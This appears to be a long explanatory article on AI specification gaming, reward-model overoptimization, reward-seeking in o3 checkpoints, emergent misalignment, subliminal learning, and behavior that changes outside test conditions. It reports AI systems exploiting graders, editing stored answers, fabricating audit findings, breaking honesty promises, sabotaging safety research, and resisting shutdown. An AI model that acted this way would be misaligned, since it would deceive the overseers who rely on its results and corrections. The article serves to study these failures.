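Suppose a legitimate attempt at a task scores at most 60 points, but one attempt in a thousand exploits a software glitch and scores 100. Someone who keeps the best of 10 attempts has a 1 percent chance of choosing one that exploits the glitch. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 percent, although the task and the scoring rule are the same. A scoring rule that worked well in a small trial may therefore fail in a full training run.

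### Four exploits

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come from the researchers themselves, and the rest come from interviews and publications. It is a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues on simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps those that score best.

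In one account from the 2020 collection, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk quickly. The program scored each creature by the horizontal speed of its center of mass. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. Falling moves the center of mass sideways, so a creature could score well without taking any steps.

The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers wanted an agent that would win the race, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course and does not require the boat to finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. Someone who read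 the scoring rule might not have foreseen the problem, because the trick also depended on where the targets were and how quickly they came back.

Replacing the automatic score with a human judge doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, people trained a robot hand to grasp an object by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the better attempt. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell how far away the hand was. The team solved this by adding visual cues for depth.

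Another case also comes from NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The software recorded a success whenever the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the player, without checking whether the Oracle was really there. By this measure, their agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more than earlier ones, but it never left the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then keeps changing its appearance, and sooner or later one next to the player looks like the Oracle.

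Earlier algorithms had attempted the same task without finding this trick. Klissarov's team suspected that their agent found it because it explored better, helped by extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of what counts as progress in NetHack. If so, earlier algorithms missed the flaw because they did not explore well enough.

These stories can't show how often such exploits happen, because researchers tend to write down the runs that surprised them. But Dharna and colleagues say experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions.

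### A discovery made the same way

Some surprises are welcome. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from lasers, crystals and other equipment. It searched for set-ups that would produce more complex entanglement, a quantum link between the properties of separate particles. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a set-up that produced 10.

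Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second did, with both possibilities in quantum superposition. The photons' crystal of origin then became another property that could be entangled. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had applied to this kind of problem. Krenn's group later found a connection between such experiments and graph theory, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

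In both this case and the NetHack one, the program broke a limit that the designer had assumed but not built in. The ten-dimensional state was what Krenn wanted, but the hallucinated Oracle was useless. The researchers could not have told from either score whether the result was useful. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand the result.

### How true performance rises and then falls

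Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Asking people to judge the chatbot at every stage would have taken too many ratings, so they let one reward model play the part of the public and called its verdict the "gold" score. They trained other reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against these imperfect copies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the result followed

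R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score since the start of this training. The constant α reflects how much the model gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The distance d between the trained model and its starting point is the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, taken over the trained model's own answers. If those answers are typically 55 times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 4 and d is about 2.

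With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Distance d | Gain in true performance R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | −0.32 |

The best stopping point in this example is a distance of about 2.7. Beyond about 7.4, the model is worse than it was before training. The proxy score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress.

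Later work supports the shape of the curve more firmly than the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found the same rise and fall. The formula fit their results well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d. Because models can exploit a preference for long answers, the researchers also tried correcting for length, but this didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

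The formula is also of limited use for forecasting, because a developer has to know α and β first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how performance depends on the amount of preference data. Without such a rule, a developer has to estimate the constants from experiments that measure true performance, the expensive step that the proxy was meant to replace. The "gold" score also came from a model, so ratings from real people might not follow the same curve.

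The curve also doesn't show what the decline will look like. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that favored positive sentiment. The GPT model began steering its stories toward wedding parties, however they opened. In at least one case, it ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

Changing how success is scored can help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behavior. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning the findings were or by whether the auditor identified a planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same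 model, although they also had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. Comparison doesn't always work, since the people fooled by the robot hand were also comparing clips.

### Models that aim at the grader

The boat-racing agent could exploit its score without knowing that a score existed. A language model, however, has read a lot about how developers train AI, so it may work out what its grader, the program that scores its answers, is likely to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

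The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These implied that the grader preferred one kind of behavior and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
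3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy did what its documents said the grader wanted, the model was siding with the grader.

The second party is necessary because a model that is given only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. To check the method, the team applied it to models they had trained to satisfy a particular party. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

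They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The 14 coding tests involved choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

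| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

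The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because that model also had safety training. The trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others, and the team can't rule out that the documents made one party more persuasive for some unrelated reason. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the checkpoints are private.

The closest substitute is Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The study was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking. The code, documents and outputs are public, so others can look for mistakes.

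Training a model to cheat appears to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to reward-hack. The original's behavior shifted by an average of 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, and the cheating version's by 86. (Reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct as well.)

### Why varied training might encourage this

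In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, contributed to it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

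As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among a set of environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to be rewarded and become a habit. With 1,000 environments, it has only 10. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts either way. It can therefore become more common than such tricks, even if the model seldom tries it at first.

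*Physics of RL*, a separate post about a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

Training in varied environments encourages both reward-seeking and doing what the user wants, because both strategies work across environments. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so accurate graders are especially important in varied training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model with the right intentions, so adding more environments may not remove reward-seeking once it has appeared.

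### What people can and cannot foresee

Exploits are most likely when the score is quick to compute, the search is strong, and the system has many possible actions. A score that is quick to compute usually leaves out part of what the designers want, and a strong search can test it millions of times. More possible actions give the system more ways to exploit that omission.

A system that writes computer code can take an especially wide range of actions. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems, and another program checked the results against a stored answer. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found the stored answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the problem easier.

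Fixing one loophole often doesn't prevent the next, even when designers are careful. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever, because the playground had no edge. After the researchers added boundaries, hiders learned to remove the seekers' ramps by pushing them through a corner of the boundary at the right angle. Seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" over to the hiders, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Anyone familiar with earlier cases could have predicted that the agents would exploit some flaw in the simulator, but to predict box surfing, they would have needed to notice that particular flaw.

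Knowledge of the setting can narrow the range of unexpected effects to consider. When researchers trained a program to control the magnetic coils of a real fusion reactor, it held the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team never to use that controller again. The reward did not account for strain, since a human engineer would have known to avoid it. The team removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it. A machine learning researcher could have warned that the program might use any coil it could control, but identifying the dangerous coils required someone who knew the reactor.

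## Training data that changes behavior far from its subject

A developer who finds an exploit can repair the score that allowed it. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples gives the model no reward to exploit, but it can still change how the model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. Some of these side effects are harmless oddities, but in one recent case, training meant to improve a commercial model's business skills also made it less honest.

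### Four kinds of side effect

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident.

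Li and colleagues produced the same effect in four newer models, each with about 30 billion weights. They gave the fine-tuned models 2,000 requests that people had typed into a public chatbot site, and another model rated each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). The fine-tuned models averaged 27.7, and the original models averaged 49.9 when instructed to be evil.

Betley's group later found that fine-tuning on outdated bird names made models answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century. Old bird names are harmless, so a filter for harmful text would not have removed them.

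Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, when a model with a preference for a particular animal generates sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on 8,747 ordinary-looking examples that people and language models had screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. The share of the model's answers about its favorite leader that mentioned Reagan rose from 9.4 percent before training to 98.4 percent after.

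Misconduct learned through reinforcement learning can also spread beyond the training task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that had learned to reward-hack on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced this spread in Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and instructions that hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

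Jose and Stastny then tested those models in other situations. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking securities rules, which would lead the firm to expand its AI program. The runs that learned to cheat ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across ten measures of misconduct. Misconduct rose at about the same point in training as cheating did, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

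### The business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 some training meant to improve its business skills and its resistance to hostile AI agents. The company later found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

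The change made the new model worse at running a business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and negotiating by email. The table shows the final balances at two effort settings.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

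Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misconduct in the simulation, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misbehavior.

This case is weaker evidence about cause than the laboratory experiments. The two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic published neither the training data nor a test in which only this training changed. It's also debatable how far the behavior was from the subject of the training data, since a model that practices bargaining with adversaries may learn that bluffing works. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) still counts the case as a surprising side effect, because the data looked like ordinary training material with no connection to dishonesty.

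### How much the bad examples are to blame

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a rise in harmful answers doesn't prove that bad examples in the training data caused it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of prompts designed to provoke them. The rate rose to 45.4 percent after insecure code and 47.85 percent after secure code. Since secure code raised the rate more, the increase on this test can't be attributed to the security flaws.

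*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the single misalignment rate usually used to measure the effect depends on the model that judges the answers, the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned, and the choice of questions. The rate can also reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behavior. When the study measured eight behaviors separately, models with similar overall rates had quite different problems, and some models with low overall rates had large changes in one behavior.

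*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it more brittle than earlier reports had implied, and seemingly minor features of the data made a large difference. Ye and colleagues add that training again on some of their datasets did not reproduce the same side effect.

Emergent misalignment is still a real effect. When Jose and Stastny ran the same training with the loopholes closed, for instance, misconduct stayed low. But a single number from one training run is poor evidence of how badly a dataset will affect a model.

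### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations of these side effects, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | How training spreads the behavior | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of persona | Pretraining teaches the model many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more likely | Traits that go together in people should change together in models |
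| Ordinary statistical learning | The model applies what it learned to similar inputs | Harm should fade as questions become less like the training examples |
| Geometry of the model's internals | Training moves the model's activations in a direction that affects many subjects | Removing that direction should reduce the harm, even in models trained on other bad data |

The persona explanation, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in 2026, is intuitive. Someone who writes insecure code without warning the user is probably careless or malicious in other ways, and someone who uses old bird names is probably from an earlier era.

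Li and colleagues favor ordinary learning as the explanation. They measured how far each test question's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were less harmful on questions farther from the training data. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using each model's best-performing layer. Predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

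The same team rewrote training examples in a different format with the same content, for instance turning medical advice into code and code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent. The format should matter much less if the model were simply learning that it is a bad character.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, harm was on average almost uncorrelated with distance from the training data (−0.08, compared with −0.75 in the fine-tuned models). They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo 3.1, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test doesn't distinguish between the explanations for that model.

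Early experiments supported the geometric explanation. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice moved in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues then tested whether this held for data in other formats. An Olmo 3.1 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. It therefore seems unlikely that all these models share a single direction for misalignment.

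A geometric explanation of subliminal learning is still the most natural one, since a list of numbers has no character and is not about pandas or presidents. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary text with text designed to make a model prefer New York. As the models read further into the slanted text, their internal states gave "New York City" a higher probability than when they read ordinary text, although the slanted text never mentioned the city.

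Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested the persona explanation on a much wider range of behavior. They pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and spitefulness, and measured how the other 23 changed. The traits formed the same three clusters in all three models. In one cluster, for example, caring about the user increased with agreeableness and decreased with punitiveness, much as one would expect in people.

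But correlations between human traits matched the side effects only loosely, at 0.32. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable, less caring and more willing to help with harmful requests, whereas psychologists would expect the opposite in people. The size and pattern of the side effects also depended on whether the team used example answers, reinforcement learning or an instruction, which the persona explanation doesn't account for. Hunter and colleagues call that explanation "directionally correct" but far from complete.

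The explanations can overlap. Li and colleagues' measure of distance is itself geometric, and a persona could be one of the patterns that ordinary learning picks up. Ordinary learning currently best explains where harm appears after fine-tuning on bad examples, while the persona explanation roughly indicates which traits will change together.

### Guessing the effect from the data

Ideally, a developer could predict the problem by reading the dataset. Ye and colleagues, at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well people can do this. They assembled 6,575 small datasets. Training a small model on each one had produced one of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and speaking like someone from the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets looked as natural as real training data.

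Twenty-five machine learning researchers read some of the examples in each dataset they were given and chose which of eight behaviors it would produce. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets and were right 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time on the same datasets.

Random guessing among the eight choices would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets produced several of the behaviors and the team accepted any of them. If only the behavior that the dataset was built to produce counts, chance is 12.5 percent, the researchers scored 21 percent, and the model scored 57 percent.

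The stricter figures are probably the better guide. When the model missed the intended behavior, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67 percent of the datasets. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where it had previously given a stock disclaimer.

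The model had an advantage on both measures, but larger models were not always better at the task. The researchers did have some sense of when they were guessing, since they were right more often when they said they were confident.

### Forecasting from experiments

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning on 50 example answers. They scored each by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the side effects matches the real order and 0 if there is no relation.

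| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the real side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Training on examples that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
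| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

The third row is the most revealing because its prediction ignores which trait the training was about. Almost any fine-tuning causes a general drift, which accounts for much of what looks like the side effect of a particular dataset. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, drifted back toward the version that had only been pretrained, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Fine-tuning appears to undo some of the character the developer added.

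Other side effects depended on the trait being trained, and some came from training that sounds harmless. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Training for cooperation raised willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. All three effects appeared in all three models, but Hunter and colleagues trained only once in each case, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

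More precise forecasts are possible when the developer has already trained the model and measured the behavior on the training subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models, using many different settings, to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. They found that the results for any two subjects lay close to a straight line:

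Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the share of bad answers on the training subject, such as medicine, and p_out is the share on another subject, such as home repairs. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects, but roughly the same values worked for different models.

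To test the line as a forecast, the team fitted it to four of the models and predicted the fifth. In the median case, the line accounted for 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent of the variation in flattery. The exceptions included training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, where β was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

### An early-warning method and its misses

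Wang and colleagues tried to forecast the size of a side effect without training the model. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations. They then added that average, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and checked whether its answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

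The table gives the share of answers that named the target when they asked Qwen3-14B for its favorite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise but badly underestimated it. It also underestimated the rise for pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, predicting 23.2 percent when the actual figure was 63.4 percent.

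The method predicted that the preference for New York would rise, but it nearly vanished. General drift may explain this miss, because training on ordinary data cut the preference even further, to 0.8 percent. The slanted data therefore raised the preference slightly relative to ordinary data. A method that starts from the untrained model can't separate the effect of the slant from general drift.

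The good predictions are also less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result as the prediction. With the Reagan data, factors between 1 and 3 gave predictions from 0 to 21 percent. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet wouldn't know which factor to choose. The method takes little compute, but it is more useful for warning that a preference might change than for estimating how much.

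### Why the forecasts differ so much

These results range from little better than guessing to nearly perfect, but they don't conflict, because the forecasters had different information and different tasks.

| Forecaster | What it had | What it had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol | The training examples and a list of eight behaviors | Which behavior would appear |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Definitions and test questions for 24 traits | How each trait would change |
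| Same training on other models | Measured side effects in those models | How each trait would change |
| Li and colleagues' distance | The original model, the training data and the test questions | Which questions would draw the most harmful answers |
| Mukherjee and colleagues' line | The trained model's behavior on the training subject | How often it would behave the same way on another subject |
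| Wang and colleagues' method | The original model and the training data | How far one preference would move |

Accuracy rises mostly with the amount of experimental evidence. The 0.71 and the 94 percent both come from already-trained models, whereas the researchers and Claude had to work from text. Accuracy also depends on which cases are chosen. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects that are hard to guess, so their figures describe difficult cases, while Hunter and colleagues started with a list of traits and measured what happened.

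The scores also measure different things. A rank correlation ignores size, so a method that predicted a third of every real change would score a perfect 1 even though every prediction was far too small. Predicting 23 percent when the actual figure was 63 percent is a failure only if the size matters. Someone deciding whether to investigate a dataset may need to know only the direction.

Nearly all of these forecasts start from a list of behaviors to check. This is a serious limitation because the people who trained a model on bird names had no reason to check whether it would respond as if it were in a different century. Ye and colleagues also tested an open-ended version, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read a dataset and proposed four possible side effects. For 19 percent of the collection, none of the four resembled the real one.

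The best available forecast is therefore a trial run, in which the developer trains a cheaper model on the same data and tests it widely. Ye and colleagues offer some support for this. They found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72 percent of the datasets produced the same behavior in all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion. The share was 84 percent for datasets whose effects AI reviewers had guessed, but only 53 percent for datasets whose effects every reviewer had missed, so trial runs may be least reliable for the effects that are hardest to foresee. The experiment also started from effects already seen in the small model, so it can't measure how many effects appear only in larger models.

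### Remedies

Anthropic addressed the problem in Opus 4.7 by removing the training that caused it. This works once a developer has found the cause and can accept losing the skill it taught. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to close the loopholes that models exploit.

When developers can't close every loophole, they can try inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable in this case. This is meant to keep the model from treating the behavior as a sign of what it should be like in general. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere was about as low as in models that had never cheated. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

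Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents. Anyone who had tested the model only by interviewing it would have thought these documents had worked. Similar documents did work when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, an association that the model didn't already have. The researchers suggest that documents create new associations more easily than they override old ones.

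Training on the reasons for good behavior has had better results, which suggests that side effects can be good as well as bad. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants it to act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. In these experiments, the less direct training carried over further.

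Mukherjee and colleagues found a more mechanical remedy for unsafe advice, which is to fine-tune only the last few layers of the network. Two common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope β, so they reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of everything. The choice of layers did change the slope. For medical training and questions about home repairs, β was 0.63 when the team trained the first three layers and 0.37 when it trained the last three. With an invented α of −1 in both cases, the formula gives:

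| Unsafe answers on medicine | On home repairs, first layers trained | On home repairs, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |
| 99% | 68% | 44% |

The benefit appears only once the model has learned the training behavior well. The choice of layers made almost no difference to flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects either way.

*An Emergent Mirage* at first found that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on a difference in length between the answers in the good and bad examples. After the team evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned, correct them, and make them misaligned again.

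## Settings of use that bring out untested behavior

A model can surprise its developer even when its training hasn't changed, because people often use it under conditions that its tests didn't cover. This kind of distribution shift led Google's team to recalibrate its breast-cancer system.

In one common kind of shift, the training data contains a clue that is missing in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue in the training photographs. But doctors would use a diagnostic program before making that judgment, when the skin was still unmarked. Any program trained for accuracy on those photographs would learn to use the ink, so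 a developer could have found the fault by asking which clues would be missing in the clinic.

### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour and colleagues were more concerned with a fault that this question would not reveal. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed.

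Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The forecaster must estimate the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the forecaster can estimate only that difference from the early case counts. Two forecasts can therefore fit those counts equally well but predict very different peaks. With invented values, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, the first would have about 30 percent of the population infected at once and the second less than 5 percent.

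They found the same problem in neural networks when they trained a standard image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On badly pixelated copies of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the usual test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

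Of the cases listed for this network, results varied most on pixelated pictures, while the standard deviation on brightened pictures was only 0.3 points. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures. Ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

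A developer can look for untested behavior by training several models with different seeds and comparing them on unusual inputs. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning sign because developers can measure it without knowing the right answers. Pairs of the 50 networks disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary test pictures, but on 51 percent of pictures from a collection that shows objects in varied settings and positions.

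Few developers can afford to train a large language model several times, so they seldom see how repeated runs would differ. In small language models, similar behavior can come from different internals. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared tiny models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to interpret ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the components most important for the task were in different layers.

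### Safe only while something stays true

Suppose a developer runs every test while some condition C holds. C might be that conversations are short, that the model works alone, or that it can tell it is taking a test. A model that is always safe will pass, and so will a model that is safe only while C holds:

P(passes every test | always safe) = P(passes every test | safe only while C holds) = 1

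By Bayes' rule, results that are equally likely under two explanations can't change their relative odds. So a million more tests under the same condition wouldn't help the developer tell which of these models they have. They need a test in which C is false, and they have to think of C before they can design one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, calculate how many possibilities a few tests can leave open. In their example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Someone tries 4, 8 and 11 and gets the same numbers back. About 288 quintillion rules (19^16) fit these results, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number unchanged, but that guess relies on a preference for simple rules as well as on the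 three results.

Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that advanced AI systems favor simple rules in roughly this way, which would help explain why they can often handle new cases. This is only partly reassuring about safety, because "behave well during tests" may be nearly as simple a rule as "behave well".

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a small model with such a condition in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They labeled multiple-choice questions either A or B and fine-tuned the model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time.

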